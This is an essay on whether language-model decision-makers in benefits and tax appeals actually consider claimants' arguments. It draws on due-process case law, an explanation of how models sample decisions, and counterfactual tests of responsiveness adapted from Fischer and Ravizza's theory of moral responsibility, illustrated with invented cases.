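# Whether AI Decision-Makers Respond to the Arguments Put to Them

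## The duty to consider what the parties say, and how a language model reaches a decision

In most legal systems, a court or official must take in and weigh what a person has to say before deciding their case. This duty to consider is part of the right to a fair hearing. American lawyers discuss it under due process, the constitutional promise that government will follow fair procedures before it deprives anyone of life, liberty or property. Judges developed the duty with human decision-makers in mind. Language models, AI systems that produce text one small piece at a time, now help judges write decisions in Shenzhen (Lim and Akdemir, 2026, *Same Words, Different Worlds*), and some people propose letting them decide cases at first instance. It is not obvious what it would mean for such a system to consider an argument, or how anyone could tell whether it had.

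In an invented case, Ruth Hallam lives on a disability allowance. The benefits agency stopped it after she missed a review on 14 May, under a rule that permits this when a claimant misses a review without good cause. She appealed by letter, writing that the agency had posted the notice to her old address two months after she reported her move, that she was in hospital on 14 May, and that she had never missed a review in six years. She enclosed the hospital discharge letter. Her submission consists of both letters, and each of her three points is an argument, meaning a separate reason to decide for her.

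A language model received the file and dismissed the appeal. Its one-page decision states that a notice sent to the last recorded address is valid, that past attendance does not excuse a later absence, and that the tribunal has carefully considered all the evidence and submissions. It does not mention the hospital. Hallam wants to know whether the system weighed anything she wrote.

### What the courts require

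The classic American statement of the duty is Chief Justice Hughes's sentence in *Morgan v. United States* (1936): "The one who decides must hear." In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum commissions that market agencies could charge on cattle sales at the Kansas City Stock Yards, and fifty lawsuits followed. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, hearing oral argument or reading their briefs, and knew the case only from conversations with staff. An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument but took no responsibility for the result. The trial court struck out these allegations. The US Supreme Court reversed, holding that the agencies could try to prove the allegations and that, if they were true, the agencies had not had the "full hearing" that the statute required.

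Hughes used "hear" loosely. Argument may be in writing, an examiner may take the evidence, and subordinates may sift and analyse it. But the officer who makes the findings must still appraise the evidence and exclude considerations that have no legal bearing on the result. Hughes reasoned that courts treat an official's findings of fact as conclusive because they assume the official considered the evidence and conscientiously drew conclusions from it. An official who never looked at the evidence has no claim to that deference. The Court based this on the statute's wording and found no need to consider the Constitution. It also dismissed the recital of "careful consideration of the entire record" in the Secretary's order. Hughes observed that if such recitals settled the matter, officials could defeat the statute "by mere assertion". Hallam's decision contains a similar recital.

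Her situation is closer to that of the New Yorkers in the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The city stopped welfare payments on a caseworker's recommendation once a supervisor agreed. A recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could send a written statement, but could not appear in person. The Court held that, before payments stopped, the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment required that the recipient have notice of the reasons, a chance to present arguments and evidence orally, and a chance to confront adverse witnesses. The decision-maker had to be impartial and decide solely on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing. To show this, the decision-maker should state reasons and identify the evidence relied on, but did not need to write a full opinion.

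The Court distrusted written submissions for two reasons. Many recipients could not write effectively, and a recipient cannot adapt a letter, once it is sent, to the issues that the decision-maker seems to find important. The second worry applies to any decision made from a file alone, however good the reader. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the majority had taken the whole scheme from its own sense of fairness and not from the constitutional text. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to require an evidentiary hearing before disability benefits end, so a claimant in Hallam's position in the United States could not count on speaking to anyone before her allowance stopped. She would still have a right to put her case at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner.

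European law emphasizes the duty to examine what the parties say. In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), a Dutch dairy farmer who wanted a larger milk quota complained that the national tribunal had passed over various arguments and refused to look at a new figure for building costs. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a tribunal to conduct "a proper examination of the submissions, arguments and evidence", but lets it judge whether they are relevant. The tribunal must give reasons, but it need not answer every argument in detail. The farmer lost on these points. The tribunal could properly leave out the new figure because it had arrived only at the oral hearing, after the other side had replied in writing.

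The farmer did win on a separate ground, the Crown's legal power to set the tribunal's judgments aside. While arguing that ground, he pointed out that no more than 2 per cent of comparable appeals had succeeded. The Strasbourg judges gave the figure no weight because Article 6 does not guarantee any particular outcome. A tribunal that rejects 98 appeals in 100 may have weighed every one of them. Likewise, a machine's high rate of dismissals does not by itself show whether it took the arguments into account.

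Article 103(1) of the German Basic Law gives everyone a right to be heard in court. The Federal Constitutional Court explains in *2 BvR 2592/18* that this right obliges judges to take note of a party's submissions (*zur Kenntnis nehmen*) and consider them (*in Erwägung ziehen*). Judges do not have to adopt the party's view or discuss every point expressly. But if a court does not address the core of a party's factual assertions on a question central to the case, the Constitutional Court infers that the judges did not consider the point, unless it was irrelevant on their view of the law or plainly unsubstantiated. According to the Kluwer Patent Blog's summary, the Federal Court of Justice presumes that judges considered the submissions they received, and says the right is meant to prevent wrong decisions caused by a court overlooking a submission.

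The Supreme Court of Canada went furthest in tying the duty to written reasons. Its decision in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), a dispute over the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies, restated how judges should review administrative decisions. Fairness does not always require reasons, but when it does, they must "meaningfully account for the central issues and concerns" of the parties, because reasons are the main way decision-makers show that they listened. Officials need not respond to every argument or make a finding on every subordinate step, which the Court thought would paralyse them. But failure to grapple with a key issue may raise doubt about whether the official was alert to the case at all. The requirement is stricter when the stakes are higher, so the reasons for a decision that threatens someone's livelihood must reflect that threat. *The Meaning of Reasonableness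 Review after Vavilov*, on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, treats this responsive justification as central to the judgment but warns that the judgment's approach to review contains internal tensions.

These courts work from different texts and require different amounts of explanation. Under *Goldberg*, the decision-maker need only state the grounds and the evidence relied on, while under *Vavilov* the reasons must answer the parties' central concerns. The courts differ much less on the underlying requirement that the decision-maker understand the submission and assess it. Australian judges have described this as an active intellectual process since *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). None of these courts requires the decision-maker to accept the argument or reply to every point.

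A judge must also be open to persuasion, a condition the judgments mostly leave implicit when they discuss impartiality. Suttle and Lillis (2026) make it explicit in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*. A judge who has settled the question before hearing one side cannot give that side a fair hearing, however patiently the judge then listens. Hearing all the parties therefore requires at least some possibility that any of them might persuade. Suttle and Lillis add that a judge should not be too easily persuaded, because we appoint judges for their own judgment, and one who always sides with the latest or cleverest speaker lets the advocates decide the case.

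Under this standard, Hallam has no right to win, or to a rebuttal of the point about her attendance record, which would not have won the appeal by itself. Her hospital stay matters more because the rule depends on good cause, a hospital stay is a very clear example of it, and she enclosed proof. If a human official had written a page of reasons that omitted the stay, it would trouble a German or Canadian court. The address argument is harder to classify. The decision mentions the address, but Hallam's complaint was that the agency had failed to update its records, and saying that the agency wrote to the recorded address does not answer that complaint.

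### Why a decision-maker must listen

Lawyers defend the duty on two grounds, and what a machine would have to do depends on which one accepts. The older ground is accuracy. Suttle and Lillis point out that the maxim *audi alteram partem* (hear the other side), in its classical origins, expressed the belief that a decision-maker who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right. The claimant knows things that the file does not contain. In *Goldberg*, a welfare case, the US Supreme Court gave the hearing before termination a single function, which was to make an initial check of the department's grounds and so protect recipients from wrongly losing their benefits. Giving reasons also helps with accuracy. The Supreme Court of Canada noted that drafting reasons makes officials examine their own thinking and can alert them to gaps in it.

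The other ground is respect for the person whose case it is. Modern lawyers usually say that fairness entitles each party to a hearing, whether or not it improves the result. The Court in *Goldberg* also touched on this idea when it invoked the nation's commitment to the dignity and well-being of everyone within its borders, although it did so mainly to explain why welfare exists and should continue without interruption.

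In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978 after his death, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller classified ways of reaching social decisions by how the people affected take part. They vote in elections, negotiate contracts, and, in adjudication, present proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Fuller held that this form of participation is what makes a process adjudication. He therefore thought a hearing was a sham if the grounds of the decision lay wholly outside what the parties had argued, because their participation had lost its meaning. He also wanted judges to give reasons, since without them the parties must take it on faith that the judge understood their arguments and took them into account.

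Fuller also made a version of the accuracy argument, and it applies to machines. He argued that people tend to fit a new case to a familiar pattern too soon and then stop looking. Forceful arguments from each side delay that judgment long enough for the decision-maker to notice what is unusual about the case. A system trained on large amounts of past text seems at least as prone to this tendency as a tired official. One very familiar pattern is an appeal dismissed because the appellant missed an appointment without good cause.

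In ordinary cases both grounds support the same conduct, but they can conflict. Suppose the agency showed that a model working only from the agency's records, without claimants' letters, made fewer mistakes than one that received them. Someone who cares only about accuracy would have to prefer the first model. On Fuller's account, that model would not be adjudicating at all, because claimants would have no part in the process. The two grounds also call for different evidence. An audit of ten thousand decisions might satisfy someone concerned with error rates, but it would not answer Hallam, who is asking about one decision and the arguments she made.

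Even if only a person can give respect, a partly empirical question about machines remains. Fuller's test depends on whether a party's arguments can shape the decision, and neither that test nor the accuracy ground depends on what the decision-maker feels. One might still argue that a hearing requires respect, so no process inside a computer could amount to one. *Morgan* offers some support for this view, since the Court spoke of a decision-maker bound in good conscience and of an obligation that is not impersonal. Anyone who takes this view will think the answer to Hallam is no, whatever the engineers find.

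### How a language model gets from a file to an answer

Earlier automated systems rarely raised this question because they had no way to take in an argument. In *Position*, Rane (2025) recounts the Idaho case of *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), in which a statistical tool built on 733 data points cut the support budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. People could not tell from the notices, which the software also generated, why their budgets had fallen, so they could not contest the cuts effectively, and the court found a violation of due process. A language model accepts Hallam's letter as she wrote it, which looks like an improvement.

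Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. "Hospital" may be a single token, while an unusual surname may take three or four. The whole sequence is called the context. It contains the agency's instructions to the model, the rule about good cause, the agency's account of events, Hallam's letter and the discharge letter. The context is the model's only source of information about Hallam. Everything else the model uses comes from its parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted beforehand in training. Most of that training made the model better at predicting the next token in a vast collection of text, and further rounds then steered it towards useful answers.

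The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, in proportions that the model computes afresh for each text. A second computation then transforms the result. After a few layers, the vector at "hospital" may carry information about the date in the same sentence. Many layers later, the vector at the end of the file may carry some information about both. Engineers did not assign any layer the task of weighing arguments. If some part of the network does weigh them, it developed during training and nobody labelled it.

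From the final vector the model computes a score for every token on its list, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. Suppose the model is about to write the outcome and only two tokens are serious candidates: "dismissed", with a score of 2.00, and "allowed", with 1.15. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 70 and 30 per cent. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. The software adds the token to the end of the context, the model computes the next set of probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

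Temperature affects how firm the model's decision appears. Halving it to 0.5 raises the probability of "dismissed" to about 85 per cent, with the same two scores. As the temperature approaches zero, the model takes the top-scoring token each time, and Hallam loses on every run. That consistency comes from the setting, so a case that stood at 70 to 30 would be dismissed every time, just like one that stood at 99 to 1, even though the first was fairly close.

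Many current models write intermediate text before they answer, called a chain of thought. In Hallam's case this might list the issues, quote the rule, note the change of address and draft a conclusion. The intermediate tokens join the context like any others, so the model computes its answer from the file together with whatever it has just written. The chance of a dismissal then becomes an average over all the chains that the model might have produced:

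$$P(\text{dismissed}\mid x)=\sum_{c} P(c\mid x)\;P(\text{dismissed}\mid x,c)$$

where $x$ is the context and $c$ a possible chain of thought. A chain that happens to bring up the discharge letter early may lead almost surely to "allowed", and one that opens with the agency's record of the address may lead just as surely the other way. Nobody can add up the whole sum, because the number of possible chains is astronomical. One can only run the same file many times and count the outcomes. The variation between those runs is sampling noise. If the true figure is 70 per cent, then about three times in ten Hallam would have won with the same letter before the same model. The page she received reports one draw.

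### Why presence in the context does not show that the model weighed a letter

The two German verbs distinguish taking note of an argument from considering it. If Hallam's whole letter reached the context, the model arguably took note of it, but whether the model considered it remains open. Comparing the model to a human judge is misleading here. We learn a good deal from knowing that a judge read a letter from start to finish, because reading takes effort and people who read a plain statement usually understand it and find it hard to put wholly out of mind. We learn almost nothing from knowing that a model processed the letter, because in the standard design, attention gives every earlier token a weight greater than zero, including the page numbers. Since the design guarantees some influence to every token in the file, that influence cannot be evidence that the model considered a particular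 argument.

The influence may also be too small to matter, or may cancel out across the layers. The model could reach its 70 per cent from the agency's summary, from typical missed-appointment cases in its training text, or from the form of the document, with the discharge letter changing only the last decimal place. Even a larger effect would not show that the model had considered what Hallam said. His letter might change the result because it is long or poorly spelled, and an official who decided the appeal on either basis would have broken the rule in *Morgan* against considerations that should have no legal influence.

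The sentence stating that the tribunal carefully considered everything came from the same process as the rest of the decision. Court and agency decisions contain many such sentences, so a model trained on them will give that wording a high probability at that point in a decision, whether or not it considered the arguments. The US Supreme Court declined in 1936 to treat a Secretary's recital of this kind as conclusive. A language model's recital deserves even less credit, because no official stakes a reputation on its truth. The chain of thought seems more informative, because the model computes its answer partly from those tokens, but the chain can mention the hospital while the answer depends on something else. Conversely, the discharge letter may have affected the outcome even if the decision does not mention the hospital.

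Rane argues from this kind of opacity that AI in its current form cannot guarantee due process and should not make decisions subject to it, because even a model's makers cannot give the causal explanation of a given decision. Her argument is strongest where the law entitles a person to know why a decision was made. The duty to consider, as the judgments describe it, requires less. The courts have asked whether the decision-maker took in and assessed the party's main points, and it is possible to know that without knowing most of what produced the decision. No court has demanded a complete causal history of a judge's conclusion, and no judge could supply one.

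The decision letter alone will not show whether Hallam's argument affected the decision, because a model that responded to it and one that did not could send her identical letters. Two models might each have a 70 per cent probability of dismissing her appeal. If she had never mentioned the hospital, the first model's probability would have been 95 per cent, so her argument made dismissal much less likely, though still more likely than not. The second model's probability would have been 70 per cent whether or not she mentioned the hospital.

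## Deciding what would count as responding to an argument

Both models dismissed Hallam's appeal, but most people would say that only the one whose probability shifted had responded to her. Whether the shift is enough depends on the standard used for responding. There are at least four, each apparently stricter than the last.

The weakest is presence, which means that the argument was in the context. Influence means that the argument also affected the outcome. Responsiveness means that it did so because of its merit. In Hallam's case, this would mean that her chances rose because a hospital stay is good cause for missing a review, and that they would not have risen if she had merely written more. Understanding, the strictest, means that a mind grasped and weighed what she was telling it.

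Presence is too easy, since any letter that reaches the model satisfies it. Influence looks more promising, because one can measure it.

### Why influence is not enough

The influence of an argument $A$ is the difference it makes to the chance of winning:

$$I_A = P(\text{win}\mid \text{file with } A) - P(\text{win}\mid \text{file without } A)$$

Winning here means getting the result the party asked for. The hospital argument raised Hallam's chance of winning from 5 to 30 per cent with the model that shifted, so its influence on that model was 25 percentage points. Its influence on the other model was zero.

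Anyone who can run the model on an edited file can estimate this number without knowing how the model works internally. But the number is misleading in cases only slightly more complicated than Hallam's.

In a second invented case, Tom Garrity drew unemployment benefit while working occasional shifts in a warehouse. The agency concluded that he had earned more than the limit and demanded $4,200 back. Under the scheme's rules, which are also invented, a claimant who exceeded the limit must repay, even if repaying causes hardship. But the agency loses its claim unless it sends notice within a year of the last payment. The agency last paid Garrity on 3 March 2025. He appeals by letter, encloses the notice and its envelope, and makes four arguments.

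| Argument | What Garrity writes | What it is worth under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agency counted one week's wages twice, and without the mistake he was under the limit. He attaches no pay record. | Wins if true, but he has not proved it |
| B | The notice came too late, because its printed date is 17 March 2026. | Enough to win alone |
| C | The notice came too late, because the postmark on the envelope is 19 March 2026. | Enough to win alone |
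| D | If he has to repay $4,200, he cannot pay his rent. | Nothing |

Suppose Garrity had sent only argument A to a conscientious official. She goes through the agency's wage entries and finds two identical amounts, which could be one week entered twice or two weeks at the same pay. She looks for a payslip that would settle it, finds none, and upholds the demand. She would also have upheld it if he had never raised the point, so A has no influence on her decision, even though she did everything the duty to consider requires.

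The timing arguments cause a different problem. An official who sees that the notice was late will cancel the demand. If we remove either B (the printed date) or C (the postmark), the other still wins the appeal for Garrity. Each argument therefore has an influence of zero, although together they decided the case. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their usual example is a victim whom two marksmen shoot at the same moment. Neither shot made a difference, given the other, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody killed him.

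Influence can also be too high. A model that becomes more likely to cancel the demand when Garrity mentions his rent (argument D) would score well on the formula, but it would break the rule in *Morgan* against taking legally irrelevant considerations into account.

So an official who meets a stricter standard does not always meet the looser ones. The official who understood argument A and rejected it meets the strictest standard but fails the influence test, which asks whether the argument changed the result. We can solve this problem by also asking whether the result would have been different if the argument had been better or worse. Philosophers who write about free will have worked out that question in some detail.

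### Borrowing a test from the theory of responsibility

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that moral responsibility for an action requires what they call guidance control. A person has guidance control when the mechanism, or process, that actually produced the action is the person's own and is suitably responsive to reasons. A traditional view instead requires that the person could have done something else.

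Fischer and Ravizza's account suits a machine because it does not depend on whether the agent could have acted otherwise in the same circumstances. At a temperature of zero, a language model normally has only one possible answer to a given file. It can still be responsive on their account, because responsiveness is a property of the process, and we discover it by asking what the same process would do if given different reasons. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, explains that other possible situations matter only because they help to specify the dispositions of the actual process. Similarly, we learn that a glass is fragile by thinking about what would happen if it fell, even if it never does.

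*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) describes responsiveness as two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to turn recognised reasons into choices and actions. The paper illustrates them with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If the buyer would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket, the buyer is receptive to at least one reason. But if the same buyer would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, the buyer is not really following the reason.

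Fischer and Ravizza therefore require regular receptivity, which means that the situations in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason must form an understandable pattern. For reactivity, they require only one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. They argue that one is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can act on one reason can act on any. Several philosophers have attacked that claim, and Fischer has since argued that the theory can survive without it.

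This middle position, called moderate responsiveness, avoids two extremes. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains that we would excuse too many people under a strong version, which requires that the agent would always act on a sufficient reason. Weak-willed people often see what they should do and fail to do it, and we still blame them. Under a weak version, which requires only one response in one imaginable situation, we would blame too many people. We would hold a shoplifter responsible just because there is a single bizarre circumstance in which the shoplifter would have refrained.

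A tribunal needs a stricter test than a theory of blame does, at least for reactivity. An official might recognise that Garrity's notice was late and uphold the demand anyway, out of laziness. Fischer and Ravizza have good reason to count the official as responsible, since we want to blame such people, but Garrity has still not had a proper hearing. The duty to consider exists for the person whose case it is, so the decision-maker must regularly act on good reasons as well as regularly recognise them. *Against Coercion* (2026), which applies Fischer and Ravizza's account to AI, holds that weak responsiveness is enough for artificial agents and that current language models arguably show some already. That may be true for the paper's purpose of working out a social contract between people and AI systems, but weak responsiveness would not be enough for someone about to lose $4,200.

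Their definition also includes the word "own." On Fischer's account, people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as fair targets for praise and blame. A language model has probably never done this. But ownership matters for deciding whom to blame, so we can set it aside when asking whether Garrity's arguments had their proper effect.

### What the test looks like for Garrity

Adapted in this way, the account gives a fairly practical test. Take argument A and prepare three variants. In the stronger one, $A^{+}$, Garrity attaches a payslip showing that he worked only one of the two weeks. In the weaker one, $A^{-}$, the file contains a letter from his employer confirming that he worked both. In the third, $\tilde{A}$, he makes the original point with the same facts in different words. With everything else in the file unchanged, a responsive decision-maker should show this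 pattern:

$$P(\text{win}\mid A^{+}) > P(\text{win}\mid A) \ge P(\text{win}\mid A^{-}), \qquad P(\text{win}\mid \tilde{A}) \approx P(\text{win}\mid A)$$

The middle sign allows for equality because Garrity's chance may already be close to zero when he has no proof, so it has little room to fall. The last sign is approximate because of sampling noise. The reworded account of wages must be as specific as the original, because a vaguer account would be weaker evidence.

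The conscientious official passes the test. She rejected argument A but would have accepted it with the payslip, which is a good part of what we mean by saying she considered it. The test also works for the timing arguments, B and C, if we try them in separate files. If each wins the appeal without the other, the decision-maker is responsive to both, even though neither made a difference in the file Garrity sent. We should also test argument A in a file without the timing arguments, because they would win the appeal whether or not he attached a payslip.

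Argument D is harder to test. Making Garrity's hardship worse should not help him, so a correct decision-maker would ignore his rent, but so would a broken system that cancelled or upheld every demand at random. One can tell them apart by keeping the argument the same and changing the rules. If the scheme allowed the agency to waive repayment in cases of hardship, the same sentence about rent would become a good reason to decide for him. A decision-maker that discounts D under the real rules but counts it under the altered ones has connected the argument to the law, while one that treats it the same way under both probably has not.

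A decision-maker can also respond to an argument in her reasons rather than in the outcome. An official who cancels the demand because the notice was late might add that the wage entries remain unclear and that Garrity should keep his payslips. If seeing a payslip would lead her to drop that remark, argument A affects her reasons even though it cannot affect the result. Written reasons are evidence of such a response only if they report what produced the decision.

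The test assumes that people can agree on which version of an argument is better, as they can when the argument is about a payslip. Suttle and Lillis deliberately study harder questions, using appeals on which at least one judge dissented, and point out that such questions have no uncontroversial answer to check a decision against. When competent judges disagree about the merit of a legal argument, a decision-maker's failure to move in the expected direction might be a fault or a reasonable difference of opinion. The test is therefore most reliable where the change in merit is obvious, as it is in many appeals about dates, wages and missing documents.

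Fischer and Ravizza also hold fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated. For an AI system, that mechanism is everything that produced the decision in Garrity's case, including the instructions, the temperature, and any software that shortened his letter before the model received it. A laboratory that tests the model alone, using the full letter, may be testing a different process from the one that decided his case.

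### A good disposition is not a hearing

Even a model that passes every version of this test might have failed Garrity. Todd and Tognazzini describe a similar problem in the theory of responsibility. They imagine Tony, who slaps you across the face to amuse a friend. Tony can see that causing pain to Jessica or Brian is a reason not to slap them, and he can see this for everyone in the world except you. His mechanism is about as responsive as one could require, since Fischer and Ravizza accept that regular receptivity need not be perfect. Yet he could not recognise the reason he should not have slapped you.

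Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such a strange gap means Tony's mechanism is not regularly receptive. Todd and Tognazzini answer that the theory would then excuse Tony for slapping Jessica, even though he knows that her pain matters. They also consider the idea that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all, so that nobody could be blind to your pain alone. They find this appealing, but it does not help, because one can imagine a Tony who is blind to everyone's pain and sensitive to everything else.

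A benefits system could have the same defect. It might respond well to printed payslips from large employers but ignore a handwritten one from a farm. Even though the farm worker's evidence was never considered, the system could score very well in a large audit, because hardly any of the appeals would include a handwritten payslip.

Todd and Tognazzini prefer to solve this by adding a requirement, receptivity to the actual reason. There must be a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises that reason. For Garrity, this means running the tests on his own file, with his wage entries and envelope, rather than on a collection of similar appeals. This solves much of the problem, and it is the main reason to prefer tests of individual files to general benchmarks.

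It does not close the whole gap, because their condition concerns what the mechanism can recognise, and a decision-maker can fail to notice something one day that it would have noticed the next. Sampling noise has the same effect in a language model. The model may be clearly able to recognise the postmark argument, but the decision Garrity received may have come from a run in which its chain of thought never got to timing.

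Theories of blame often focus on ability, because we blame people for overlooking things they could have seen. But in a hearing, overlooking a person's argument is itself the wrong. Each person is owed due process in their own case, so an agency cannot satisfy it by showing that its system usually notices postmarks. Tests of disposition can still provide evidence about a single case. If the outcome consistently follows the merit of Garrity's timing arguments across many runs of his own file, it is reasonable to infer that it did so on the run that decided his case. This is still an inference from a pattern, much like the one courts draw about human officials, whose thoughts they cannot inspect either.

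### Whether considering needs a mind

Many people will object that a system could show a perfect pattern of responses without having considered anything, because only a mind can consider. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a similar division in the literature on whether AI systems can be moral agents, between writers who think a sufficiently complex functional organisation could be enough and writers who think current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality, or the ability to act for reasons at all. The first group is close to functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a judgment because of its causes and effects, whatever the thing that has it is made of. For a functionalist, a system that was responsive enough, in enough ways, would be considering the arguments.

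In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues against this with an example close to Garrity's. Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google cloud service to draft rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts and documents, which would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each draft. Pasquale worries that referees will sign whatever they receive, but his deeper objection is to comparing the system to a human law clerk. Clerks apply legal reasoning to a world they have some experience of, whereas generative AI, he writes, is "merely a next-token predictor". He thinks a legal opinion should come from real intellectual and emotional engagement with the case. On his view, a model given a long description of Garrity would only be predicting the words of someone who appreciated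 his situation.

Pasquale accepts automation for simple matters with low stakes, such as a camera that records a car running a red light, provided that people can appeal to a human fairly soon. For most other decisions, he wants courts to require active consideration by a responsible person, relying on the Australian cases that follow *Tickner*. He concedes that it may be very hard to tell afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments or left a machine to refute them.

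A functionalist can reply that "next-token predictor" describes the form of a model's output and how the model was trained, but not how it produces that output. Predicting how a careful decision on Garrity's appeal would continue may require working out whether 17 March falls after 3 March and what follows if it does. If the prediction changes correctly with every relevant change in the file, it is not obvious what calling the model "merely" a predictor adds. Emotional engagement does not always improve decisions. An official who felt the threat to Garrity's home keenly might give weight to argument D, which the rules exclude. But an official who has done casual work might know why a man like Garrity has no payslip and ask his employer for one. Here lived experience improves accuracy, and a model would need to have learned the same thing from text.

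The reply does not address Pasquale's other concern. One of the judges in *Tickner* required the minister to appreciate who was making the representations, and Pasquale takes this to mean an appreciation only a human can have. If claimants are entitled to that, an AI cannot provide it, however consistently it answers correctly.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, offers a more theoretical version of the objection. He contrasts a thermometer that displays 22°C with a person who sees a dog in a yard and thinks that a dog is there. The thought means something to the person who has it, while the reading means something only to the people who use the thermometer. When the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They may generate several lines of reasoning and pick the most frequent or consistent,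 but on his view they never recognise and evaluate "reasons as reasons".

His thermometer would pass a crude test of responsiveness, because its reading rises with the temperature and does not change with the colour of the wall, but nobody thinks it considers the weather. A functionalist has to say that considering an argument takes much more than tracking one quantity, and that the difference lies in how many kinds of reasons a system can handle, including kinds its designers did not foresee. This seems right, but it makes considering an argument a matter of degree, and nobody has said how much is enough.

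Keshet's case against the models rests largely on how engineers train them. He argues that the training objective captures statistical regularities in language rather than meaning, so models recognise patterns without grasping anything. But an objective determines what training rewards, and doesn't by itself determine what kind of process emerges to earn the reward. Natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human judges who can respond to arguments. Keshet is also arguing about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires commitments that an agent can own. Even if he is right that nobody should blame a language model, Garrity's postmark could still have won him his appeal for the right reason.

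In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) sets consciousness aside and argues that current models cannot follow norms because of how they work. Sarma holds that anything governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute and stop when about to cross one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on people's preferences, combines all values into a single score. Sarma concludes that a model trained this way can only trade values off against each other, so it cannot treat any of them as an absolute boundary.

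This bears on argument D. The rules exclude hardship altogether rather than giving it a low weight. If Sarma is right, enough hardship should tip the model towards Garrity, however low the weight the model gives it. One can test this by making his circumstances steadily worse while leaving the law unchanged. Sarma's argument is weakest where it moves from training to the finished model. A network that learned from a single score can still learn a rule with a sharp cut-off, and when it decides a case it computes a fixed function and has no score to maximise. If the outcome stayed the same however badly off Garrity was, that would count against Sarma's conclusion, but it would not guarantee that the model kept to the boundary in untested cases.

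The closest a court has come to this debate is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 and stating that this included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had never decided to waive the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part.

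Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much, and he had reached no conclusion on the request, so he had made no decision, despite what the letter appeared to promise. The law firm Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* records that an application for special leave to appeal to the High Court failed.

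This supports only limited conclusions. A human officer was in charge of the request and had not dealt with it, and nobody suggested that the template had dealt with it instead. The majority took their formula from a refugee case about whether a tribunal member had finished deciding when a late submission arrived. No one in that case doubted that the member had thought about the matter. The majority also accepted that the formula might not suit every issue. If a court applied it literally to full automation, the results would be odd. Garrity's dismissal would not be a decision, and an agency could disown any automated letter it later regretted.

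Justice Kerr, dissenting, wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when agencies already use automated systems to decide in bulk, and he noted that some Australian statutes treat a computer program's decision as the agency's own. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. A functionalist could go further and define a "mental process" by what it does. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the trial judge had looked for deliberation, assessment or analysis, and one can at least ask whether a machine does any of these.

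Kerr's approach protects people who rely on official letters, but it does not help with the duty to consider. He would have held that the tax office made a decision even though its officer had never reached a conclusion about waiving the interest. On that approach, a decision can be made without consideration, and Garrity fears that this happened to him.

Some objections to AI decision-makers don't depend on whether a machine can weigh arguments well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be exposed to judgment themselves. Their central example is the criminal jury, where a juror can look at the defendant and think that she might have been in his place. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI,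 and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that this exposure makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) calls role-reversibility a "quaint" precondition for judging. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, gives a fuller answer, which resembles the functionalist one. He argues that reversible roles are valuable because they serve further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. We may need role-reversibility to keep human judges in check but not machines. That is plausible if the aim is to prevent carelessness or cruelty, but much less so if the value lies in being judged by an equal, since there is then no further end for a machine to achieve by other means.

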